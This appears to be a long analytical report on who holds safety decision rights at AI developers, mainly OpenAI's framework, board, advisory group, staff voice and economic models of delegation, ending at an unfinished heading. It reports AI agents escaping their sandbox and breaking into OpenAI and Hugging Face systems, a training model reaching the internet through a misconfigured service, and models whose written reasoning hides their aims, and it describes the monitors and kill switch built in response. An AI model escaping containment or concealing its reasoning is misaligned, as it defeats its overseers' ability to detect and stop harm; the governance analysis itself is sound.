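# Who decides on safety at AI developers: decision rights, staff participation and the evidence on both

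## What it means to hold a decision right or to take part in a decision

A decision right is the recognised power to make, approve, block or reverse a decision. At the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decision rights over safety determine who may start training a model, release it, or stop the training or release. Participation is any arrangement by which people below the final decision-maker take part in the decision, whether they only give an opinion or hold a vote or a veto. Most of the strong evidence on its effects comes from other kinds of organisation, where social scientists have studied participation for more than sixty years.

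Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to release it next week. Its testers have tested whether the model can break into a well-defended computer network. It failed in most attempts and made some progress in a few, and the testers suspect it would have got further with better tools and another two weeks. The tests therefore don't settle whether the model is safe to release.

Deciding whether to release a model involves at least six separate rights, though it may look like a single decision for the chief executive. These are the rights to choose the test and set its pass mark, to order more tests and find the computing power for them, to judge whether the result counts as dangerous, to propose a narrower release, say to a few trusted customers, to approve or refuse the plan, and to withdraw the model later if it causes trouble. Someone also sets the default, perhaps without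 noticing. If the tests show neither danger nor safety, the model is released under a rule that releases go ahead unless a tester shows danger, but held back under a rule that they wait until a tester shows safety.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to keep people in control of AI development. It describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Someone whose only right is to take part in the final meeting therefore arrives after others have settled much of the matter.

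### Proposing, approving, carrying out and monitoring

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), an economics paper, provides the usual way to divide such a decision into steps. The four steps are initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how well the people who made the decisions performed, and rewarding them accordingly). In the release example, a product team initiates by proposing the release, the chief executive or a committee ratifies it, and engineers implement it by putting the model on the company's servers with its safeguards. Logging what the model does after release counts as monitoring in this sense only when someone uses the logs to judge the people who proposed and ran the release.

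They group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They argue that in most large organisations different people hold the two, because managers who do not bear the financial consequences of a decision may choose what suits themselves. An owner who runs a small firm loses her own money when she chooses badly. She also has most of the relevant knowledge, so splitting the steps would do her more harm than good. In a large organisation, many people each hold detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on, so it makes sense to let them propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor those decisions. One manager can still propose one decision and approve another, as long as nobody has exclusive control of every step of the same decision. Accountants similarly advise that a clerk who bills customers should not also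 record their payments.

Hierarchy provides much of the control over decisions, with a board of directors at the top that can hire, fire and pay the senior managers. But Fama and Jensen also gave weight to what colleagues easily learn about each other by working side by side. Superiors lack this information, but a board can use it if it seeks out managers below the top. On this account, staff contribute to the control of decisions even where they have no vote.

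Fama and Jensen's argument gives AI developers a good reason not to let the team that wants a release also approve it. It gives much less assurance that whoever approves the release will weigh danger to the public. Fama and Jensen were concerned with protecting people who have a financial claim on the organisation, and their evidence is that organisations that separate the steps of a decision survive in competition. Survival reflects costs to owners and customers. A model that harms people who neither own the company nor buy from it may not threaten the company's survival, so a board that faithfully looks after its investors could still ratify the release.

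Monitoring also has to be quick enough to inform decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got past network restrictions during training and testing. The agents compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. One incident does not establish a typical delay, but in two months a company can make several more decisions based on a mistaken view of its models.

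### Formal and real authority

The person whose approval a company's rules require may not be the one who actually makes the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A subordinate who knows much more than a superior can have real authority without formal authority, because a superior who knows little about the options will usually rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse. This is more likely when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Their example is an outside examiner who first sees a doctoral thesis when it is finished and by then has little choice but to accept it.

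A chief executive who reads a two-page summary the night before a release is in much the same position. Real authority may then lie with whoever wrote the summary, whether the testers or the product team. The gap between the written rules and practice can therefore favour caution or haste, and only someone who knows where the information came from can tell which.

Research on worker participation must also account for the gap between formal rights and influence. Weber, Unterrainer and Höge (2019), in *Psychological Research on Organisational Democracy*, reviewed studies of firms whose rules give at least a third of employees a part in important decisions. They measured those rules separately from the influence that individual employees thought they had, because some cooperatives, for instance, employ wage workers who have no vote. An assessment of a staff vote at an AI developer would likewise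 need to check both the voting rules and how much influence employees think they have.

### A scale of participation

Researchers do not agree on what counts as participation. *Preferences and Perceptions of Workplace Participation*, a cross-cultural study, notes that some researchers restrict the word to formal institutions such as works councils, while others include everyday dealings between supervisors and staff. Lundmark (2023), in *A power-sharing perspective on employees' participatory influence over organizational interventions*, arranges forms of decision-making by how much power managers share, from deciding alone, through consultation and shared decisions, to handing the decision over. Safety decisions need a finer scale because the power to block matters so much in them.

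| Step | What people below the final decision-maker can do | How it could look in the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn what managers know or have decided | All staff see the test results before the release |
| Voice | Raise a concern without waiting for an invitation | A tester writes to the head of research that the test ended too early |
| Consultation | Give a view that the decision-maker must hear and may set aside | A safety group recommends and others decide, as with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
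| Joint decision | Settle the matter with managers on equal terms | The testing lead and the product lead have to agree on one release plan |
| Veto | Block a decision without imposing another | The security lead can refuse the release but cannot order a narrower one |
| Delegated decision | Decide alone within agreed limits | The testing team chooses the tests and declares them complete |

European Union law defines the lower steps, information and consultation, neither of which obliges the employer to agree. Information means that the employer gives employees' representatives data to examine, and consultation means an exchange of views and a dialogue (European Union, 2015).

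Voice is harder to define. *Literature review on direct worker participation* (Franca, Kirov and Tros, 2024) quotes a definition wide enough to cover almost any attempt by employees to have a say, alone or together. The narrower meaning, speaking up with concerns or suggestions to someone who could act on them, is more useful for safety because it distinguishes a tester who warns the head of research from one who complains at lunch. Whether a tester speaks up depends partly on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment. A written ban on retaliation may support that belief, but a team can still expect punishment despite the ban.

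Consultation attracts the most suspicion. Lundmark warns that it can turn into pseudo-participation, in which managers seek acceptance for what they have already decided, and that staff may stop making suggestions if they see that these have no effect. Outsiders could check for this if developers published how many decisions changed after a challenge, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. They consider that figure more informative than the number of times anyone stopped anything.

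A veto differs from stop authority, which is the power to halt work already under way without asking permission. The standard example is the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line, under a rule that nobody may be punished for pulling it. Someone with a veto over release but no stop authority could keep a model from the public but could not interrupt its use inside the company.

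Staff can also be high on the scale for a small decision. Weber and colleagues distinguish tactical decisions, which matter to part of a firm over the medium term, from strategic ones, which matter to the whole firm for years. A testing team that has full control over its tests is on the top step for that decision but may have no say in the release. Lundmark observes that managers often mix the steps, deciding the aim alone, consulting on the method and delegating the execution.

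### The decisions that bear on safety

To say that staff at a developer "have a veto" therefore means little until one knows over what. Seven decisions matter most:

- starting a training run, or continuing one after a warning;
- internal deployment, that is, letting the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without public release;
- public release, including the choice of who gets access and with which restrictions;
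- judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards;
- accepting the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place;
- allocating staff and computing power to safety work;
- changing the safety framework, the published policy that says which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides.

The last two decisions get less attention than a release but can matter more. A testing team that is short of computing power will produce more inconclusive evaluations, and the default then applies. Whoever can rewrite the safety framework can remove a veto that the framework created. The decisions also differ in whether they can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall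 the copies. Rights over an irreversible decision therefore have to be used before it is made.

Most research on participation deals with smaller decisions than these. Weber and colleagues note that a large majority of the quantitative psychological studies left out firms in which employees have binding influence over top-level decisions, so those studies mostly describe participation at the lower levels of otherwise hierarchical firms. A finding about teams that choose their own working methods may apply to a testing team, but it is weak evidence about a staff vote on release.

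### Staff, boards and outsiders

Staff participation is one of several checks on management. It can be direct, when employees deal with managers themselves, or indirect, when representatives such as a works council or a trade union act for them. *Cross Cultural Analysis of Direct Employee Participation* cites a definition of direct participation as opportunities that management provides or supports. Management can usually withdraw the opportunities it provides, unless a contract or a law guarantees them.

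A board oversees management and, unlike a testing team, can dismiss the chief executive, but it relies heavily on managers for information. Staff take part in a board's decisions only if they sit on it or elect someone who does. Outside evaluators, auditors and regulators need not be paid by the company, but they depend on what the company or the law lets them see.

The distinction between staff and outsiders has started to become less clear. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but object that such evaluators still lack independent funding and any power to halt work. They contrast the evaluators with bank supervisors, who have both. The comparison seems fair with regard to authority, but it cannot show that giving evaluators the power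 to halt work would make AI development safer, and Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### Two outcomes: goal attainment and staff wellbeing

Goal attainment is the degree to which an organisation achieves its stated aims. An AI developer has at least two kinds of aim, output and safety, and a single score for both would hide how participation affects each. Suppose the testers in the example use a veto to delay the release by three weeks. The project misses its deadline, which counts as a failure on output, but the delay may have prevented serious harm, or it may have held up a harmless model without any safety benefit. A study that measured only output would count the veto as harmful in either case.

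The two aims also differ in how easy they are to observe. Everyone can see whether a release was on time, but a harm that testers prevented leaves no trace, and a reckless release that happens to do no damage looks like a success. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge a decision by what people knew at the time and whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warnings in writing. They also warn that a surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A safety team that blocked every release would have an equally good record, so reviewers must count needless refusals as errors too.

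Staff wellbeing is how people fare at work, including their satisfaction, strain and health. Its main link to decision rights is job control, which is how much say workers have over how they do their work and over decisions that affect it. *Contextual work design and employee innovative work behavior* measures influence on one's own working conditions separately from influence on company decisions. A researcher at an AI developer could easily have a lot of influence on their own working conditions but none on company decisions.

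Having more influence is not always pleasant, either. Tannenbaum (1962) expected that greater control throughout an organisation would raise motivation and job satisfaction, but noted that the added responsibility also causes psychological strain. The person whose veto holds up a release bears some of that strain. Wellbeing and goal attainment can therefore move in opposite directions, and staff who feel better for having had a say may still have helped to make a bad decision.

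### Kinds of evidence

Company rules and laws show who holds formal authority but reveal little about who holds real authority. Economic models show when a superior gains by delegating a decision, on assumptions that may not fit an AI developer. Experiments come closest to isolating the effect of participation because researchers can assign it at random, though usually for tasks much smaller than a release. Meta-analyses combine many studies, so they are subject to the weaknesses of those studies. Most of the 60 field studies that Weber and colleagues pooled collected data at only one point in time, so they cannot show whether influence makes employees content or contented employees perceive more influence.

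Aviation, medicine and mining provide evidence on speaking up and stopping work when lives are at stake, but people understand the hazards in those fields far better than those of a new AI model. Interviews and surveys of people who do AI safety work record the experiences they are willing to share. Cases from AI developers show what particular boards, executives and employees did under pressure. A single case can prove that a safeguard can fail, but estimating how often requires many cases, and there are not yet many from AI developers.

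## Who decides under company rules and the law

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, describes the steps that lead up to the decision. It covers abilities that could contribute to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three of them: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

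Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical capability opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. It needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

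### One release, step by step

One mark of High capability in cybersecurity is that a model can carry out whole attacks by itself on reasonably well-defended targets. Testers of the model discussed earlier could not establish whether it can break into a well-defended network, so their doubt bears directly on whether it reaches the High threshold.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, agents that staff use only internally if they are a substantial advance, and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, makes the final decision.

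The model then goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and submit it to the SAG. The report should include the testers' suspicion that the model would have got further with better tools. That suspicion should carry some weight, because OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

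The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve human experts or outside evaluators. If the result is still unclear after a deep dive, the framework sets no default, and the SAG has to judge the evidence as a whole. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. That practice is cautious, but it does not bind the SAG in future decisions.

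Staff write a Safeguards Report for any model that has crossed a threshold. The report lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The SAG may then recommend the release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. The SAG therefore already takes some account of the drawbacks of delay before the chief executive weighs them again.

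The recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership, the framework's term for the chief executive or the designated person. Leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk and makes the final decision on the release. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review that decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

The framework sets no waiting period, so it does not require the board to review a decision before the release. If the release includes the model's weights, reversing the decision later cannot undo it.

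This procedure meets Fama and Jensen's condition that nobody should control every step of a decision. The team that wants the release does not approve it, and the board monitors the person who does. But the chief executive also allocates the resources for the safeguards and appoints the people who judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

### How much power the Safety Advisory Group has

Members of the SAG serve for one year, and leadership chooses whether to reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. OpenAI says it keeps terms short to bring in fresh views while retaining some experienced members. The short terms also mean that a member who opposes the chief executive over a release needs the chief executive's goodwill to be reappointed.

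OpenAI also states that the SAG cannot "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without its participation. This seems intended to stop the group from blocking a release by never finishing its review. The SAG's recommendation normally informs the decision, but if leadership thinks it cannot wait, it can decide before the recommendation arrives or without one. That makes the SAG's role slightly weaker than consultation.

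The SAG has firmer rights earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm and form the basis for the thresholds. It also decides which doubtful cases the framework covers and can ask for deeper tests. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, these rights could give the group considerable real authority. A chief executive can disagree with a written finding that a model has crossed the High threshold, but usually knows less about the tests than the SAG does. OpenAI also keeps a record of the SAG's decision and reasoning.

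All of these rights depend on the framework, which leadership can change. The SAG reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision, as with a release.

Leadership may be able to weaken the required safeguards without changing the text. An existing clause lets OpenAI adjust them if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The company itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

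### What employees may do

Any OpenAI employee may request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Employees may also use an internal reporting policy to report a suspected violation of the framework or a concern about how the company applies it. OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating these reports and to taking corrective action when they prove correct. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures to people outside the company, as a later section explains. On the scale of participation, ordinary staff have information and voice under the framework, but they do not vote on releases or choose the SAG's members.

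The right to a summary may be more useful than it looks. An employee who learns that the SAG advised against a release that then went ahead knows that leadership overruled the group. Outsiders cannot make this comparison, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a deployment decision but not the SAG's recommendation. But employees can only request a summary if they know there is something to ask for, and the summary may leave out details that would show the SAG had misread a test.

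### Stopping work in progress

Version 2 mostly covers the period before a release. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems during research, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced new rules for research itself in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Under these rules, automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If these teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

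The rule gives the teams authority to stop work. If they are still unsure when the time is up, the work stops by default, whereas the release procedure has no such default. OpenAI probably accepts this default for research partly because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken refusal to release a product.

Fortune describes the rule as more binding than OpenAI does. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the new procedures call for an immediate pause. OpenAI writes that the teams are "expected to pause the activity" in its current implementation. The company's announcement also does not specify who may end the pause. If the head of a research project can restart the work an hour later on their own judgement, the teams' power to stop it is much weaker.

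For models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, the monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) in which the model uses tools. For Astra, which is more capable, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

The rule applies only when the monitoring raises an alert, so it does not cover anything the monitoring misses. Fortune cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their aims in this way.

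Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident in September 2026, when a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is encouraging but an easy test, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to that incident. The September incident is better evidence of how quickly the system works, but it is only one case.

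In November OpenAI added a technical way to carry out such decisions. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the system checks whether a job is still authorised each time the job requests output from a model. Once a researcher or the monitoring system has told Control Room to end the job, the job gets no more output, even if its own program keeps running. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that all requests also fail if Control Room itself breaks down.

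The 35 seconds are the shortest part of the process. If the alert takes 30 minutes and the teams use their full 30 minutes, about an hour passes before anyone gives the order. It is unclear whether researchers can stop a colleague's job or only their own. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often anyone has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those cases followed false alerts. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether staff feel free to end jobs.

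### Reviews between stages and the delayed rewrite

In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument about the risks of an activity, backed by evidence, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

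By November, part of this had become a requirement. According to Raj, every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Whoever approves the safety case therefore has something close to a veto over such research before it starts.

On 18 November OpenAI set out how a model moves from research to use inside the company and then to the public. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needs a safety review before each step. The SSC has oversight, and the SAG "may" review the matter. That wording makes the SAG's part optional, whereas version 2 sends it the reports on every covered model. The new reviews fill a gap in version 2, which covers only some internal deployment. For example, version 2 applies to internal agents that are a substantial advance, and it requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model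 with High cyber capability.

OpenAI has announced these additions in separate posts rather than in the framework itself. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI said it would bring its safeguards for training and deployment together in the framework. The company does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 rules are still the fullest statement of who decides.

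The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. In September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It released another model with the same rating in November, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. OpenAI's stated expectation was weaker than a promise, and the company did describe stronger safeguards when it announced Astra's rating. Version 2 also requires a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. But leadership judges whether the company has done so, and makes every other final decision under the framework.

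The table shows how OpenAI's rules, including the 2026 additions, apply to the seven decisions that matter most for safety. "Leadership" again means the chief executive or the designated person.

| Decision at OpenAI | Who prepares or recommends | Who decides | Who can stop or reverse it | What other staff may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing a training run | Staff who write the safety case | Whoever approves the safety case, with final decisions left to leadership | Teams on call after an alert; the board | Order a job stopped through Control Room |
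| Internal deployment | Safety reviewers, sometimes the SAG | Leadership | The board | Report a suspected violation |
| Public release | The SAG | Leadership | The board | Request a summary of the results and the SAG's recommendation |
| Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold | Staff who run the tests | The SAG, subject to leadership | Leadership; the board | Request the same summary |
| Accepting the remaining risk | The SAG | Leadership | The board | Request the same summary |
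| Allocating resources to safety | The SAG | Leadership | The board | Raise a concern |
| Changing the safety framework | The SAG | Leadership | The board | Raise a concern |

Nobody below the chief executive can veto a public release. The board can stop a release, but only if it learns of the plan in time and steps in on its own initiative.

### Other developers

Many of OpenAI's competitors have comparable documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The policies share elements such as capability thresholds, partly because the companies borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that a framework from Meta influenced its criteria for which abilities to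 track. Companies with similar thresholds could still give decision rights to very different people.

*OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the framework's beta version, welcomed the power of OpenAI's board to overrule the company's leadership. It called this commitment rare because developers seldom gave their boards specific information or any specific power other than removing the chief executive. The post also said that Anthropic had committed to having its board approve changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and to sharing test results with the board.

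OpenAI's board thus has an explicit right to intervene in a single release, while Anthropic's has an explicit right to approve the rules for all releases. A board that approves the rules doesn't need to follow every model closely, but it has to foresee the difficult cases. A board that reviews releases can respond to each case as it comes up, if someone tells it in time.

Control over the rules has already had large consequences at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company adopted version 3 of its policy. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that this version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's clause on other developers' safeguards works similarly. A competitor's conduct can therefore change how much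 caution each company's rules require, and no one with decision rights inside the company can prevent that conduct.

Independent researchers have begun to rate such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The study rates what the frameworks commit each company to do, so a high governance rating is evidence of good commitments but little evidence that executives keep them. For decision rights, the governance rating is also worth reading separately, because detailed rules on testing could make up for vague rules on who decides in a company's overall rating.

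### Responsibility under the law

According to the same study, new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account and build them into reporting requirements. A framework that began as a voluntary policy can thus gain legal weight.

OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies parts of it to specific legal obligations. The two main obligations come from California and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a frontier AI framework that documents how a developer manages catastrophic risks, including its organisational procedures. The EU's AI Act is accompanied by a code of practice, under which OpenAI maintains a safety and security framework.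 The new document is the public summary of that framework.

The legal document sets a lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The company can therefore have legal duties for a risk that is not severe enough for the procedure that goes through the SAG to the chief executive. Under the legal document, the SAG's recommendations also inform the written justification for why a model's risks are acceptable.

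OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with the Californian act in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For further detail on how OpenAI governs deployment, the document refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive or a delegate decides.

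One company can therefore be legally responsible for a release that another decides on. A regulator in Europe deals with the Irish company, although the chief executive in the United States may decide on the release. The Irish board has a duty of oversight, but the document sets out no procedure for it to refuse a European release that the chief executive has approved. Its directors may well have that power under ordinary company law. Whether they would use it depends on what they learn before a release and how independent they are of the parent company, neither of which is clear from the document.

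The rules give more people a role in changing the legal document than in changing the Preparedness Framework. The SAG, the heads of two safety teams, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may propose updates. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI presents material changes to the SSC and to the Irish board "for oversight" and publishes them with reasons within 30 days of the update. It must also assess the document at least every 12 months and, under the European code, draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow it.

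Publication makes it harder to weaken a rule unnoticed, but it can come up to 30 days after the change, so outsiders may learn of a weaker rule after it has taken effect. Ordinary employees again have no formal role in the process, although OpenAI expects employee reports to be one way it learns of safety incidents.

State authorities can also act after the event. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Such a lawsuit may lead executives to decide differently next time, but it gives the state no part in decisions about particular models.

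### Outside assessors and the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, goes further on outside checks than OpenAI's own framework. NDTV Profit (September 2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and that no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

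Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses outside evaluators if it considers deeper testing warranted and suitable evaluators are available. The accord makes outside assessment a standing commitment, though the company could still abandon it without breaking the law.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors and, as ITPro reported, linked them to its commitments under the accord. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Depending on the task, the assessors may see unreleased model versions,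 source code, training data and monitoring records, and may talk to the staff responsible.

The publication terms show how independent the evaluators are. The commentator Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently, although it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

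These terms allow an assessor to embarrass the company, which is a form of influence. But if an employee tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo may be unable to publish this unless the company agrees that it is true.

Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects to the limits on their work. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Instead, the assessors have short assignments, no access to the company's internal chat and limits on whom they may talk to. Zvi's more important objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor checking this could establish how often leadership overruled the SAG, or whether teams paused their work after 30 minutes. The current assessments should reveal more about OpenAI's models than about how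 its executives make decisions.

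## Theoretical models of delegation, vetoes and committees

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive decides. Economists have modelled what an organisation would gain or lose under other arrangements, such as leaving the decision to a better-informed subordinate or giving several people a veto. The models' assumptions may not fit an AI developer, but they show which facts the choice of arrangement depends on.

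### Delegation and the effort to find things out

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority comes from a model in which a superior and a subordinate choose one project or none. The superior could be a chief executive and the subordinate the head of a safety team. The projects could be plans for releasing an AI model, each with its own safeguards. All the plans look alike at first. By making an effort, the superior has a probability E of learning what every plan is worth, and the subordinate has a probability e. Someone who learns nothing would rather choose no plan than pick one at random, because some plans are very bad.

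The superior gains B from her favourite plan, and the subordinate gains b from his. Their interests partly agree, so she can expect αB from his favourite and he can expect βb from hers, where α and β are above 0 and at most 1. If she keeps the right to decide, she imposes her favourite whenever she knows which it is, and otherwise accepts his proposal. With C(E) and c(e) as the costs of their effort, they can expect:

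- superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E)
- subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e)

If she delegates, he picks his own favourite whenever he knows it and follows her suggestion only when he doesn't:

- superior: eαB + (1 − e)EB − C(E)
- subordinate: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − c(e)

Each of them increases effort until the burden of a little more equals the expected gain. While the superior decides, a small increase in e is worth (1 − E)b to the subordinate, because his findings count only when she has none. After delegation it is worth (1 − βE)b, which is more whenever β is below 1, so he works harder. She investigates less, because her findings now count only when he has none. She also loses control, so when both know the plans (probability Ee), she gets αB instead of B.

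Whether delegation benefits the superior depends on α and β, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose B and b are both 1, the superior knows the plans 60% of the time whoever decides, and the subordinate's effort e reduces his payoff by e²/2. If β is 0.5, he learns the plans with probability 0.4 when she decides and 0.7 when he does. Delegation then raises her expected gain, before subtracting her own effort, from 0.74 to 0.81 if α is 0.9, but lowers it from 0.68 to 0.53 if α is only 0.5. Aghion and Tirole also found that a subordinate's trust in the superior is a reason not to delegate. With α and β both at 0.9, he works almost as hard when she decides as when he does, and delegation no longer raises her expected gain.

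The argument applies to work in which nobody knows beforehand what there is to find. When both sides know what would count as misconduct, such as embezzlement, closer checking makes the subordinate behave better. A developer therefore has a reason to let testers decide how to search for unknown dangers, but no similar reason to relax its checks on whether a product team ran the required tests.

A superior's authority can also reduce what her subordinate tells her. Suppose he learns something early on that would make her own investigation easier. In the model, he shares it only if β is greater than e, that is, if he gains more from her being well informed than he loses by being overruled. A safety team that expects the chief executive to use its early findings to argue for a looser plan may withhold them until its case is complete. An independent subordinate does not fear being overruled and,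 in the basic model, always shares what he knows.

Under an intermediate arrangement, the subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can stop the project later at some loss. She will do so only if the damage exceeds that loss. This could suit experiments on a developer's own servers, but not an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights, where it would amount to full delegation.

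All these results concern what is best for the superior and, like Fama and Jensen's argument, give no assurance that anyone will weigh harm to the public. As one exception, Aghion and Tirole think contracts or the law should protect employees from orders they find offensive, such as orders to cover up a scandal or pollute a river.

### Asking for advice, delegating or keeping a veto

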